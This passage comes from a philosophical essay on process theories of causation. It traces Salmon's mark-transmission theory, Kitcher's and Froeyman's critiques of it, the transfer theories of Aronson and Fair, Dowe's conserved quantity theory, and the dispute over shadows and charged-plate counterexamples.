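Kitcher starts from the baseball that breaks a window and supposes that a gust of wind had cooled the glass some time earlier. The window is a causal process, and it connects the gust to the shattering just as the ball's flight connects the bat to it. Kitcher says we blame the bat and not the gust because, if the bat had missed, the ball would have had a different momentum and the window would not have broken. No such counterfactual is true of the gust. He then asks why we still need the processes once we have the counterfactuals. He imagines a time traveller who eats a sandwich, vanishes,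 and reappears years later with the sandwich in his stomach. No continuous process fills the gap, but it is still natural to say that the sandwich is there because he ate it.

The time traveller should not worry Salmon much, since Salmon meant his theory to describe our world, where, as far as we know, nobody skips years. The gust of wind is a more serious problem because cases like it are common.

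Salmon had been uneasy about counterfactuals himself, and in 1984 he tried to justify using them by showing how experiments can test them. One of his examples came from Patrick Maher and Richard Otte. Two billiard balls collide on a transparent table lit from above, and their shadows meet on the floor below. Ball B changes direction, and so does its shadow. We want to say that ball B would have gone straight on if the balls had not met, but not that its shadow would have gone straight on if the *shadows* had not met. Yet simply comparing rolls with and without a collision seems to support both statements, because whenever the balls miss each other, so do their shadows.

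Salmon's solution was to test the second statement differently. In his test, the balls collide as before, but a light under the table keeps ball A from casting a shadow on part of the floor. Ball B's shadow still changes direction there, so it did not need to meet another shadow to turn.

This is clearly the right experiment, but Kitcher asked how we know that. We choose it because we already believe that a lamp under the table will remove a shadow without disturbing the balls, and that belief is causal knowledge. Salmon's method works for scientists, who have plenty of causal knowledge and can use it to gain more. But because the method takes some causal knowledge for granted, it does not explain how we first come to know about causes. Salmon had hoped to meet Hume's challenge on this point.

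Froeyman goes further than Kitcher. He reads the principle of mark transmission as only a test by which people can recognise causal processes. In his view, a process is causal because it can take part in causal interactions, which Salmon defines by counterfactuals. Froeyman concludes that the 1984 theory is a counterfactual theory of causation with a slightly unusual vocabulary. He seems to be right if we go by the wording of the two principles, though Salmon certainly did not intend this.

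### Shadows that seem to carry marks

Other critics tried to show that pseudo-processes can transmit marks too. Dowe's example is the shadow of the Sydney Opera House. Early in the morning, the leading edge of the shadow is closer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House. As the sun climbs, the edge draws back across the patch of ground halfway between them, and from then on it is closer to the Opera House. The change happens at that one place and lasts without further intervention, so the shadow appears to have acquired and transmitted a mark. Sober gave a similar example in which a spot of light acquires the property of occurring after someone has bolted a glass filter in place. In Kitcher's version, a car scrapes against a wall, and its shadow becomes the shadow of a scratched car.

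Froeyman thinks that such examples damage only the test, not the theory itself. But Salmon's principle of causal interaction also uses the term "characteristics" without defining what counts as one, and Kitcher used this to extend his example. Suppose the car's shadow first touches a certain stone in the wall at the moment of the scrape. The shadow becomes the shadow of a scratched car, and the stone becomes a stone that a shadow has touched. Both changes last, and according to Kitcher neither would have happened if the shadow and the stone had not met. By Salmon's principle, the two have interacted causally.

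All of these properties concern a thing's relation to something else, and Salmon had a good reply to them. He said a property can serve as a mark only if a physically possible detector at that location could establish its presence. The detector may be connected to a computer. When we measure temperature with a thermocouple, for example, we read an electric current, which the computer may convert into a temperature using the laws of physics. But the computer may not receive information from detectors anywhere else. An instrument at the edge of the Opera House's shadow can register how bright the ground is, but not where the Harbour Bridge is. Similarly, an instrument in the car's shadow cannot detect a scratch on the door. Salmon had worked out the necessary ideas in an earlier chapter of the 1984 book, and he regretted not having applied them to marks.

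The reply does not cover what Kitcher called derivative marks. If a child in a moving car holds a flag out of the window, the car's shadow acquires a flag-shaped bump. A detector on the road could register the bump, which lasts as long as the child holds the flag out. The natural response is that the child acted on the car and not on the shadow, so this was not a local interaction with the shadow. But the shadow does meet an altered pattern of sunlight where it falls. Although the alteration began somewhere else, every mark has earlier causes, including the red tint that somebody produced by moving a filter.

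Salmon's best defence seems to be that the shadow keeps meeting the altered sunlight. New light reaches the road at every moment, so the bump has to be made again and again, just as the filter had to travel with the spot on the wall. Another of Kitcher's cases is harder to dismiss. A vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink, casting a shadow. Someone throws an object so that it lands on the edge of the shadow and slides beside the vehicle at exactly the same speed. The outline of the shadow changes when the object lands and stays changed, though nobody touches the object again. Salmon might say that the shadow and the object keep interacting. But then a baseball also keeps interacting with a piece of chewing gum stuck to it, and chewing gum on a baseball is a clear example of a mark.

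### Processes that are never left alone

The theory's exclusion of sound is harder to accept than its odd result in the rare case where an object lands on a shadow at exactly the right speed. A sound wave travels because each layer of air pushes the next. Under the principle of mark transmission, we have to consider what the wave would be like without interactions, but without them there would be no wave. Yet sound is obviously a causal process, and Salmon himself counted it as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds electric currents and falling bodies, which depend on the fields that move them. Everyday objects raise the same problem. A child with a smudge on one cheek interacts with other things by breathing and eating, and would not survive long without doing so.

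Salmon could not simply drop the requirement, because if additional interactions are allowed, someone who runs along the wall with a red filter makes the spot transmit a mark. Forbidding only the interactions that affect the mark would correctly allow the child's breathing and rule out the runner's filter. But whether something affects a mark is a causal question, and the theory was supposed to explain causation without assuming it. This seems the most damaging objection to marks, because it arises for almost every process we meet in daily life.

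By 1994 Salmon had given up the mark as a definition and adopted a version of Dowe's proposal that causal processes carry conserved quantities. This was not a complete change of mind, because even in 1984 he had regarded the ability to transmit a mark as a symptom that a process was already carrying something else, which he called information, structure or causal influence. He later wrote that the trouble with counterfactuals should have shown him that marking is a useful experimental method for tracing causal processes but cannot explain what they are. A doctor who injects a radioactive tracer can follow a patient's blood around the body, but the blood was carrying oxygen along the same route before the injection.

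## Skyrms and Dowe: a causal process has a conserved quantity

If a mark only reveals that a process was already carrying something, a theory of causation should specify what the process carries. Energy and momentum are obvious candidates from physics, since a baseball arrives at a window with both and its shadow arrives with neither. Some philosophers had built theories on these quantities well before Salmon gave up marks, and they thought of causation as a transfer from one object to another.

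### Transfer theories

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerrold Aronson's 1971 theory of causation has three parts. First, an effect is an "unnatural" change in an object, one that would not have happened without outside interference. Second, the object that causes the change must be touching the object that changes. Third, the causing object has a quantity before contact, such as velocity, momentum or heat, and transfers it to the other object on contact. Causation runs in the direction of the transfer.

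On this theory, a radioactive nucleus that decays by itself does not undergo an effect, because nothing interferes with it. All causation is also direct on this theory, so a batter whose bat never touches a window does not, strictly speaking, cause it to break.

Aronson's list of quantities was also too broad, because it included velocity. If a ball of 0.17 kg, rolling at 2 metres a second, hits a stationary ball of twice its mass head on, and no energy goes into heat or sound, the light ball bounces back at 0.67 metres a second and the heavy one moves off at 1.33. The light ball's velocity has fallen by 2.67 metres a second, but the heavy ball's has risen by only 1.33, so half of the velocity supposedly transferred is unaccounted for. Momentum does balance, since the light ball loses 0.45 kg m/s and the heavy ball gains the same amount. Describing causation as a transfer therefore requires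 a quantity whose total stays the same.

Fair (1979), in *Causation and the flow of energy*, limited the transfer to energy and momentum. On his theory, A causes B if we can redescribe A and B in terms of physical objects, and some energy or momentum passes from A's objects to B's. He thought physicists had discovered what causation is, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Fair, a student of David Lewis, offered his theory as an alternative both to Lewis's view that effects depend counterfactually on their causes and to the older view based on laws.

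The redescription is the hard part. If John hits Bill out of anger, Fair needs to find the physical objects that underlie the anger and trace the energy from them to John's fist. Fair did not claim to be able to do this, and thought a full account would have to wait for a complete, unified science.

In *What's right and what's wrong with transference theories* (1995), Dowe raised three difficulties for Aronson and Fair. One is the direction of causation. If you drop an ice cube into a warm drink, energy flows from the drink to the ice, so Fair can say that the drink caused the ice to melt but will struggle to say that the ice caused the drink to cool. Another is persistence, as when a spacecraft's own inertia keeps it moving and nothing is transferred to it.

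The last difficulty is that Fair's theory requires the *same* energy to be present in the cause and in the effect. Suppose a ball gets one joule of energy from each of two blows, then loses one joule when it hits a cushion. There seems to be no fact about whether it lost the joule from the first blow or the second, just as there is no fact about which of two bank deposits you have spent.

### What Skyrms contributed

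Skyrms (1980), in *Causal necessity*, moved from energy and momentum to conserved quantities in general. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dowe credits Skyrms with the first explicit formulation of the idea, but calls it a "brief suggestion" and cites a single page. The book is about two hundred pages long and mainly covers laws of nature and how people use them, including in conditional statements and in talk of causes and effects. Skyrms deserves credit for the idea, but Dowe developed the detailed theory and the arguments for it.

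The more general term saves philosophers from having to revise the theory whenever physicists discover another conserved quantity, but it adds fewer new cases than one might expect. Electric charge is conserved, for example, but every known particle with charge also has mass, and therefore energy.

### Dowe's two definitions

Dowe first published his theory in 1992 and defended it in further articles and in his book *Physical Causation* (2000). It consists of two definitions:

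1. A world line is a *causal process* if and only if its object possesses a conserved quantity.
2. An intersection of world lines is a *causal interaction* if and only if the objects exchange a conserved quantity there.

Nearly every word in these definitions has a special meaning.

An *object* is anything that science or common sense recognises as a thing, including electrons, waves, fields, chairs, people, shadows and spots of light. The rest of Dowe's first definition is supposed to exclude shadows. Dowe also requires one and the same object throughout, and he takes this sameness as basic.

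An object *possesses* a quantity if science truly attributes that quantity to it. The amount may change and may be zero. Hausman (2002), in *Physical causation*, a review of Dowe's book, explains that an uncharged glass rod possesses charge, though the net amount is zero, whereas a beam of light does not possess even a zero amount. This contrast is hard to find in physics, where the charge of a photon is zero. Light is causal either way, since it has energy and momentum. But Dowe does need such a contrast for shadows, because he has to say that a shadow has no momentum at all, whereas a ball at rest has a momentum of zero.

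Dowe holds that our best current theories determine which quantities are *conserved quantities*. These quantities include mass-energy, momentum, charge and angular momentum (the momentum of rotation). Defining conservation without using the idea of causation is a separate problem.

An *exchange* occurs at an *intersection*, where world lines meet, when the amount of the conserved quantity changes in at least one incoming object and at least one outgoing object, in accordance with the conservation law. Neither object has to give something in return for what it gets, though the word "exchange" may suggest a trade.

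These definitions avoid many of the problems with the mark theory. A sound wave counts as a causal process because it has energy and momentum, even though it could not exist without constant collisions between air molecules. Likewise, a child with a smudged cheek can breathe and eat and still count as a causal process. Neither definition requires us to ask what would have happened to a process if nothing had interfered with it, or mentions the "characteristics" that Dowe found too vague in Salmon's theory.

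### Collisions, splittings and mergers

Salmon's principle of causal interaction covered only cases in which two processes meet and then separate, so their world lines form an X on a spacetime diagram. Dowe's second definition also covers interactions whose world lines form two other shapes.

If one object splits into two, the world lines form a Y. This happens when a nucleus of uranium-238 decays into a thorium nucleus and an alpha particle. The uranium has 92 units of positive charge, of which the thorium keeps 90 and the alpha particle takes 2. If the uranium was at rest, the two products fly apart with equal and opposite momentum. Aronson had to deny that anything causal happened here. Dowe can count the decay as a causal interaction because three world lines meet at one place and conserved quantities are exchanged there.

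If two objects merge, their lines form the Greek letter λ, with two legs at the bottom and one stroke at the top. Suppose a 0.17 kg lump of clay, moving at 2 metres a second, hits an identical lump at rest and sticks to it. The combined lump moves off at 1 metre a second. Its momentum is 0.34 × 1, or 0.34 kg m/s, the same as the first lump had before the collision. Half the energy of motion has become heat, but the total energy is unchanged.

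If we turn the diagram upside down, a Y becomes something like a λ and an X stays an X. The definitions apply equally well either way up, because Dowe uses the light cones to separate the lines on one side of the meeting from those on the other, but treats "incoming" and "outgoing" as interchangeable.

### One collision, three observers

Dowe's definition also does not specify which object gives and which receives. A collision between two billiard balls shows why this improves on Fair's account. Each ball has a mass of 0.17 kg. The first rolls to the right at 2 metres a second, hits the stationary second ball head on and stops. The second ball then moves off at 2 metres a second.

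The first ball had a momentum of 0.17 × 2 = 0.34 kg m/s and a kinetic energy of ½ × 0.17 × 2² = 0.34 joules, and the second ball now has both. (The two numbers are the same only because the speed is 2 m/s.) So Fair would say that energy and momentum flowed from the first ball to the second, and that the first ball's motion caused the second ball to move.

An observer who travels to the right at 2 metres a second, alongside the first ball, subtracts 2 from every velocity. For this observer, the first ball is at rest until the second comes in from the right at 2 metres a second and hits it. The second ball then stops and the first moves off to the left, having received all of its energy of motion from the second.

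A third observer, travelling to the right at 1 metre a second, sees the balls approach each other at equal speeds and bounce back at the same speeds. For this observer, neither ball gains or loses energy.

| Observer's speed to the right | First ball's velocity, before and after (m/s) | Second ball's velocity, before and after (m/s) | Energy gained by second ball | Rightward momentum gained by second ball |
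|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 2, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 0.34 J | 0.34 kg m/s |
| 1 m/s | 1, then −1 | −1, then 1 | 0 J | 0.34 kg m/s |
| 2 m/s | 0, then −2 | −2, then 0 | −0.34 J | 0.34 kg m/s |

In general, an observer moving to the right at *u* metres a second finds that the second ball gains 0.34 × (1 − *u*) joules, so the direction of energy flow reverses when *u* exceeds 1. If causation runs in the direction of this flow, observers will disagree about which ball acted on which, and we have no physical reason to prefer one observer to another. Even the billiard table is moving, since the Earth's rotation carries it along at up to several hundred metres a second.

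Fair cannot use momentum instead to identify which ball is the giver, even though all three observers agree that the second ball gains 0.34 kg m/s to the right. Momentum has a direction, and gaining momentum to the right is the same as losing momentum to the left. In the last row, it is at least as natural to say that the second ball brought 0.34 kg m/s of leftward momentum and gave it to the first.

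Fair could also accept that causation depends on the observer. That would be a major concession for someone who thinks causation is an objective physical relation, and it is unnecessary. All three observers agree that the balls' motions changed when they met and that the balls exchanged momentum. Dowe's definition requires only this, so the collision counts as a causal interaction for all of them. If he had allowed only energy, rather than any conserved quantity, the observer in the middle row would have had to say that no interaction took place.

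### Causes and effects

The three observers also agree about which motions came before the collision and which came after. But Dowe's two definitions do not imply that the earlier motions are the causes. They cover only the first of three questions that Dowe (2000) distinguishes in *The Conserved Quantity Theory*, a chapter of his book: what causal processes and interactions are, what connects a cause to its effect, and what distinguishes a cause from its effect.

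Dowe uses forks like those of Reichenbach and Salmon to explain the direction of causation. He does not say that causes always come first, because he thinks that in certain quantum experiments a measurement affects the earlier state of the particles. The spoiled dinner, for example, screens off the correlation between the two students' illnesses, and usually no later event also does so. Dowe calls such a fork "open" to the future. He holds that causation runs in the direction in which a fork is open or, where there is no open fork, in the same direction as most causation in the world.

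Hausman replies that this gives us at most a sign of the direction of causation. Suppose that whenever A caused B, a wise and immortal raven croaked "B is the effect". We would have an objective way to tell causes from effects, but we still would not know what the difference was. Hausman wants to know why we can use causes to control their effects but not effects to control their causes, and he sees no connection between this asymmetry and open forks.

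He seems right that the two definitions cannot answer this. They link a broken window to the throw of a ball in exactly the same way as they link the throw to the broken window. Dowe can say that it is sensible to treat the link and its direction separately, since we need a link before we can ask which way it runs. But Hausman thinks direction is much more than half of what a theory of causation should explain.

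### Koons on exchange

*Review of Physical Causation by Phil Dowe* complains that the word "exchange" needs more explanation. Its author, Robert Koons, suggests that what passes from one ball to the other is a particular instance of energy or momentum, an idea Douglas Ehring had argued for in another theory of causation. Koons says that Dowe rejected this promising idea without argument.

Koons uses an example to show what Dowe loses by rejecting it. Two things each lose the same amount of energy, and two others each gain that amount. Either of the first two could have given its energy to either of the others, with equal probability. So there are two possible accounts of which caused which, and the amounts gained and lost are the same in both.

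In most real cases Dowe has an answer. If light carries the energy across, there are two pulses, and we can trace the world line of each from its source to its destination. The problem remains only when all four objects meet at a single place. Then the theory does not determine which gave energy to which, but there may be nothing to determine, for the same reason that nobody can say which of your deposits you have spent.

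Koons also doubts that conservation laws are enough to describe interactions even within physics. One of his examples is Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from being in the same state. The billiard balls can illustrate his point. Conservation of energy and momentum permits exactly two outcomes: either the balls swap velocities, or the first ball continues at 2 metres a second and the second stays where it is, as if the first had passed through it. The forces between the balls' atoms and, in part, the exclusion principle prevent the second outcome.

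So we cannot use Dowe's theory to predict when an exchange will occur. The second definition could still be true, since the balls do exchange momentum in the outcome that actually happens and would not have interacted in the other. But a complete account of how physical causes work requires more physics than the conservation laws.

### What kind of claim is this?

Dowe calls his theory an *empirical analysis*. In *Causation and Misconnections*, Dowe (2004) explains that this means it describes an objective feature of the actual world and draws its main support from our best scientific theories. He contrasts it with *conceptual analysis*, an attempt to describe the concept of causation that people already have. Philosophers test a conceptual analysis by checking whether it agrees with our intuitions about particular cases.

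Dowe gives three reasons to distrust this method. Nobody has tested whether philosophers' intuitions match other people's, and he has noticed that philosophers tend to have intuitions that suit their own theories. The method also encourages far-fetched examples about worlds with gods, demons or very different laws. Finally, our intuitions may reflect an interest in who is responsible. We say that striking the match caused the explosion and do not mention the oxygen, because the match was under someone's control.

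The distinction helps Dowe when critics object that there could be causation in a world without conservation laws. In *The Conserved Quantity Theory Defended* (2000), he answers objections of this sort by insisting that his theory is not primarily about our concept of causation. He points out that physicists do not worry if their account of energy conflicts with what people say about feeling energetic.

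Hausman thinks the comparison with energy is misleading. Physicists can ignore the everyday meaning of "energy" because the word has a precise technical role in physics and they can test claims about energy by experiment, but "causation" has no such role in any science. If Dowe ignores what ordinary people and scientists mean by the word, Hausman argues, his theory will "float free of both physics and philosophy". Dowe may correct some of our beliefs about causes, but his theory has to agree with most of the central ones.

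Koons similarly thinks Dowe's approach threatens to turn a theory of causation into a "watered-down version" of current physics. He also accuses Dowe of inconsistency, because Dowe relies on common sense about what objects there are and uses intuitions against rival theories, but dismisses intuitions that count against his own. Kris McDaniel, whose review the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, asks what could justify believing an empirical analysis. He adds that such an analysis would have little point unless it at least picked out the same actual cases as a correct analysis of the concept.

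Herrera (2024), in *Teoría de las cantidades conservadas*, develops these worries into an argument that Dowe's claims about his theory are incompatible. Dowe says the theory identifies what causation is, that it is true only because our world happens to have certain laws, and that evidence could refute it. Herrera argues that if causal processes merely happen to have conserved quantities, the theory gives us a way to recognise causal processes but does not explain what makes them causal. To refute the theory, we would have to find a causal process with no conserved quantity. We could do that only if we had another way to identify causal processes, and physics does not supply one.

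Kistler's method in *Physics' Contribution to Causation* (2021) could meet much of this criticism. He first lists what scientists and other people normally expect of a cause and its effect. They are separate events, and no signal between them would need to travel faster than light. The cause makes the effect more probable under certain conditions, and the effect depends counterfactually on the cause, again under certain conditions. We can also change the effect by intervening on the cause. Kistler does not think these conditions together define causation. He then hypothesizes that, in the actual world, the pairs of events that meet most of them are those in which some amount of a conserved quantity passes from one event to the other.

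The discovery about water worked this way too. People could identify water as the stuff in rivers and rain before chemists found out what it was made of, and chemists could have been wrong about it. Kistler's list likewise lets us identify causes without mentioning conserved quantities, so we can look for causes that do not fit the hypothesis. Dowe could adopt this method without changing either of his definitions, but he would have to treat our ordinary judgements about causes as evidence instead of dismissing them all as mere intuition.

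### Does the theory collapse into Fair's?

Froeyman argues that, once we remove what is unnecessary from Dowe's theory, only Fair's is left. The argument has three steps.

The first concerns immanent causation, as when a spaceship's own inertia keeps it moving. Anton Froeyman asks what the cause and the effect are in such a case. If the ship's earlier motion causes its later motion, he says, we are using causation to explain how the ship stays the same ship, and have not explained causation. If the ship's inertia at a given moment causes its motion at that moment, we have said nothing, because inertia is just another word for that motion. He concludes that immanent causation is an empty idea and that, on Dowe's theory, all causation consists of interactions.

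In the second step he removes processes. Objects possess the conserved quantities, and a world line is only the history of an object, so we can say that two balls exchange momentum without mentioning world lines. In the third step he observes that the remaining account, in which objects interact by exchanging a conserved quantity, is very close to what Fair proposed in 1979.

The first step is the weakest. Inertia is a body's resistance to changes in its motion, not another word for motion, and a ball at rest has as much of it as the same ball rolling. The claim that the ship's earlier motion is responsible for its later motion also has content. Aristotle held that a moving body needs something to keep pushing it, so he would have expected the ship to stop. And Dowe does not use causation to explain why it is the same ship, since he takes the sameness of objects as basic, as Froeyman himself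 reports.

Froeyman's second step is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the theory could be stated in terms of causal objects and pseudo-objects, without processes. But this changes only the wording. When a batter hits a ball through a window, there are two interactions, one at the bat and one at the glass. A theory that included only the interactions would not connect them. Dowe connects them by the ball's history, which he needs whether he calls it a causal process or the career of an object.

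On the third step, Froeyman admits in a footnote that Fair's transfer has a direction and Dowe's exchange does not. He treats this as a detail, but whether the three observers can agree about the collision of the two billiard balls depends on it. Dowe also does not need the energy in the effect to be the very energy that was in the cause, so he avoids the problem of the two joules. Dowe had raised both difficulties for Fair, along with a third, persistence, which his first definition covers.

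Still, Dowe's account of interactions owes a great deal to Fair, and he described his theory as an attempt to combine the strengths of Fair's and Salmon's. He took from Salmon the idea of a process that runs from one interaction to the next. This part of the theory depends on Dowe's assumption that objects keep their identity over time. The bat is causally connected to the broken window because the same ball left the bat and reached the glass, and Dowe does not try to explain what makes it the same ball.

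## Possession or transmission: Salmon's revised theory and the dispute over shadows

Dowe's work persuaded Salmon to give up marks, but Salmon revised Dowe's definition of a causal process. Dowe's 1992 version required only that the process be the world line of an object that "manifests a conserved quantity". Salmon rewrote this four times in one 1994 article, mostly because each wording would have counted some shadow or spot of light as a causal process. He and Dowe came to agree on which processes are causal, but not on what makes them causal. Dowe thinks a causal process need only *possess* a conserved quantity, while Salmon thought it must *transmit* one.

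### Four revisions

Salmon first replaced "conserved" with "invariant". An *invariant* quantity has the same value for all observers, however they move. Momentum is conserved but not invariant, because a moving train has none for its passengers and a great deal for someone standing by the track. Electric charge is both. Kinetic energy, which Dowe had used in one of his examples, is neither, since collisions often turn some of it into heat. Salmon made the change because observers who disagree about a train's momentum still agree about which events are causally connected, and he thought the definition of a causal process should not depend on the observer either.

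The new wording counted a cat's shadow as a causal process. Suppose a lamp comes on in a dark room, a cat walks past it, and the lamp goes off. Observers in relative motion may disagree about the time *t* and the distance *x* between the shadow's first appearance and its last, but under relativity they must agree on *c*²*t*² − *x*². The shadow therefore has an invariant quantity. But this quantity belongs to the shadow's history as a whole, whereas a proton has its charge at every moment. So Salmon's second change was to require that a causal process have the quantity *at each moment of its history*.

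But a shadow might seem to have zero electric charge at each moment. Physicists attribute zero charge to some things, so Salmon could not reply that zero is never a real amount. A hydrogen atom has zero charge because the charges of its proton and electron cancel out. A photon has no charged parts, but an energetic photon passing near a heavy atom can turn into an electron and a positron, which have opposite charges. Salmon therefore accepted that photons have zero charge, and excluded shadows by requiring a *nonzero* amount.

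A photon then needs some other invariant quantity to qualify as causal, and Salmon chose its speed, which is *c* for every observer. He seems not to have noticed that a moving spot of light can have the same invariant speed. If a lamp turns once a second and shines on a wall about 47,700 km away, the spot on the wall moves at exactly *c* for every observer, so it has the quantity that is supposed to make a photon causal.

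An anonymous referee found another way to get around the requirement that the quantity be "nonzero", by inventing a quantity called electric-charge-plus-seventeen. A shadow has 17 units of it, for every observer and at every moment. Salmon answered that the quantity must have a "natural zero". Absolute zero is natural because nothing can be colder, but the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. A body with zero charge neither attracts nor repels other bodies electrically, whereas nothing special happens to a body whose charge-plus-seventeen is zero. Salmon believed that all the usual conserved and invariant quantities have natural zeros, but admitted that he could not prove it.

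Salmon made the last change to his theory in response to the rotating beacon example. He had argued in 1984 that energy appears regularly all along the path of the spot of light, and Dowe had replied that this energy belongs to the wall. Salmon then considered the wall itself, treating the series of patches that the lamp lights from moment to moment as a single object. This object has energy at every moment, but it does not carry energy along the wall, because the lamp supplies each patch afresh. Salmon concluded that a causal process must *transmit* its quantity.

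Salmon defined transmission from A to B much as he had for marks, but he now ruled out only those interactions between A and B that exchange the quantity in question. Unlike the 1984 principle, this definition involves no counterfactuals. It also avoids the mark theory's circularity, because he now defined an interaction as an exchange of a quantity, without mentioning transmission.

### Back to conserved quantities

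Salmon later gave up his preference for invariants. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, pointed out that quantities that aren't conserved can change without a cause. When two pulses of light cross, for example, each is changing position, but neither affects the other. To exclude such changes, Salmon would have to say that they would have happened anyway, the kind of counterfactual he was trying to avoid. A thing's charge, by contrast, can change only if something else gains or loses charge.

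Salmon went back to conserved quantities in 1997, mainly because he needed conservation to answer another of Hitchcock's objections. He also made two repairs that Dowe had asked for. The words "from A to B" had assumed a direction, which Salmon wanted to leave open, and the definition of transmission had lacked an "only if". In substance, his final definitions are:

1. A *causal interaction* is an intersection at which world lines exchange a conserved quantity.
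2. A world line is a *causal process* if and only if, at every moment of its history, its object transmits a nonzero amount of some conserved quantity.
3. A process *transmits* a conserved quantity between A and B if and only if it has a fixed amount of the quantity at A, at B and at every stage between them, and no interaction between A and B exchanges any of that quantity.

Dowe accepts the first definition, replaces "transmits a nonzero amount" with "possesses" in the second, and thinks the third unnecessary.

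Salmon corrected Dowe on one point about conservation. In 1992 Dowe had defined a conserved quantity as one that is conserved according to current theories. Salmon held that current theories give us reason to believe a quantity is conserved, but that only the world determines whether it is. For example, physicists once believed that parity, a quantity connected with mirror symmetry, was always conserved. In the 1950s, work by T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang led to the discovery that some radioactive decays do not conserve it, and this was already true when physicists believed otherwise. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dowe likewise describes current theory as our best guide to what is conserved.

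### Two reasons to exclude the lit strip

Salmon excludes the lit strip because its energy comes from outside. Dowe excludes it because, although it has energy, he denies that it is an object. He accepts that the spot is an object, but excludes it because it has only properties such as size, shape and speed, none of which is conserved.

To explain why, Dowe invents an object *x*. For a while *x* is the coin in his pocket, then the red pen on his desk, then his watch. At every moment *x* has mass and energy, but nothing has gone from being a coin to being a pen. Dowe calls *x* a time-wise gerrymander, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to suit a party. He requires an object to be "wholly present" whenever it exists, and thinks neither *x* nor the lit strip meets this requirement.

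Salmon agreed about *x*, but only because it jumps from place to place. The lit strip has no such gaps, and he saw no reason to deny that the patch lit now is the whole strip at this moment. Dowe answers that the patch lit now and the patch lit a moment ago are different patches, so no single thing has been lit throughout. This answer relies on sameness over time, which his theory takes as basic.

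Dowe (1995) also argued in *Causality and Conserved Quantities* that Salmon's definition of transmission does not help. If transmission is only regular appearance, and energy appears regularly along the strip, then the strip transmits energy. Salmon replied that this overlooks the clause about interactions. He was right about the lit strip, because the lamp gives energy to each patch. But the clause is no help if a pseudo-process can keep a constant amount of some quantity without being resupplied.

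### A shadow on a charged plate

Hitchcock described such a case. Suppose a metal plate has an even charge of 2 microcoulombs per square metre, and a shadow with an area of half a square metre slides across it. The shadow always covers 1 microcoulomb of charge. This amount is constant and nonzero, charge is conserved and invariant, and no lamp has to supply it. By Salmon's 1994 definitions, the shadow transmits charge and is a causal process. The mark theory would have correctly classed the shadow as a pseudo-process, since any charge we added where it fell would stay behind when it moved on.

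Hitchcock raised a similar problem for the definition of an interaction. Suppose two of these shadows cross, and the objects casting them happen to turn so that one shadow grows to 0.6 square metres while the other shrinks to 0.4. The first now covers 1.2 microcoulombs and the second 0.8. The total is still 2, so the shadows seem to have exchanged 0.2 microcoulombs of charge, although no charge has moved.

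Dowe and Salmon both reply that the charge belongs to the plate, not the shadow. This is convincing, but Salmon saw that a critic could ask instead about the shaded part of the plate, considered only while it is shaded. That part does have charge. Dowe can dismiss it as another gerrymander, but Salmon could not, because he objected to relying on an unexplained notion of sameness.

Salmon instead added the corollary that when two or more processes with a conserved quantity overlap, the amount in the region of overlap must equal the sum of the amounts they carry. Consider a fixed patch of the plate that has 1 microcoulomb of its own. If the shaded part carried another microcoulomb across the plate, the patch would have 2 microcoulombs while the shadow covered it and 1 again afterwards. The patch has 1 throughout, so Salmon concluded that the shaded part carries no charge.

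Choi (2002), in *Causation and gerrymandered world lines*, argues that the corollary has a counterexample. It seems to fail even for a table. If a 15 kg table has a 10 kg top, the two overlap where the top is, but that region contains 10 kg, not 25 kg. Salmon could say that the table and its top are not separate processes, since the top's mass is already part of the table's. But a critic can say the same about the shaded part, whose charge is already part of the plate's. The corollary works for things that each have their own separate amount of a quantity, but the dispute is about whether the shaded part does.

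### A plate with twice the charge on one side

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Choi's examples, in which the density of charge on the plate doubles at a boundary. Suppose the density is 2 microcoulombs per square metre on the left and 4 on the right, and the same shadow moves from left to right. The shaded part of the plate has 1 microcoulomb before it crosses the boundary and 2 afterwards. It coincides with the fixed patch of plate just to the left of the boundary, then moves on and gains charge. According to Choi, Salmon has to count this intersection as a causal interaction because a conserved quantity changes there, even though the plate itself does not change.

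Salmon could answer that an exchange must leave the total unchanged. The fixed patch keeps its 1 microcoulomb throughout, so the total charge of the two things rises from 2 microcoulombs before they meet to 3 after. He had insisted on this kind of conservation when he explained why a baseball broke a window and a nitrogen molecule that struck it at nearly the same moment did not.

But the total charge also stays the same if we combine Choi's plate with Hitchcock's crossing shadows. Suppose a second shadow of the same size crosses from right to left and meets the first at the boundary. The shaded parts have charges of 1 and 2 microcoulombs before they meet, and 2 and 1 afterwards, so the total is 3 both times. We therefore cannot show that this is a false exchange by checking the totals. Dowe avoids the problem by denying that the shaded parts are objects.

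### Does Dowe need an account of identity?

Salmon thought that this advantage did not justify Dowe's reliance on *genidentity*, the relation between stages of the same thing. He gave examples to show how hard this relation is to understand. A boat may have had so many repairs that none of its original planks remain, yet we call it the same boat. The difficulty is worse in quantum physics. When two identical particles collide and recoil, we cannot say even in principle which outgoing particle is which incoming one, and this affects the measured probabilities of scattering at different angles.

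The quantum example does not refute Dowe. His definition of an interaction requires the amount of some conserved quantity to change between incoming and outgoing objects, but it does not require each outgoing object to be identical with an incoming one. So he can say that two processes end at the collision and two others begin.

Sound waves are a bigger problem. Dowe counts a sound wave as an object and its world line as a causal process, but different air has the wave's energy from one moment to the next. The lit strip also consists of different bits of wall at different moments. So he cannot exclude the strip on the grounds that its material changes or that it lacks continuity. The obvious difference is that each layer of air gets its energy from the layer before it, while each patch of wall gets its energy from the lamp. But this is a causal difference, and it is close to what Salmon meant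 by transmission.

Dowe could refuse to give any reason, since he takes identity as basic. Or he could appeal to his rule that objects are things that science or common sense recognises, since neither recognises the lit strip as an object. In *The Conserved Quantity Theory Defended*, he answers critics who dislike the theory's notion of identity partly by stressing that the theory is an empirical analysis. That is a fair reply to someone who merely finds the notion unintuitive, but it does not explain why the wave is one object and the strip is not, and the theory cannot classify them correctly until we know that. So Dowe seems to need an account of identity, and it cannot be Russell's, because Russell explains the identity of things by causal lines.

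### How long does one process last?

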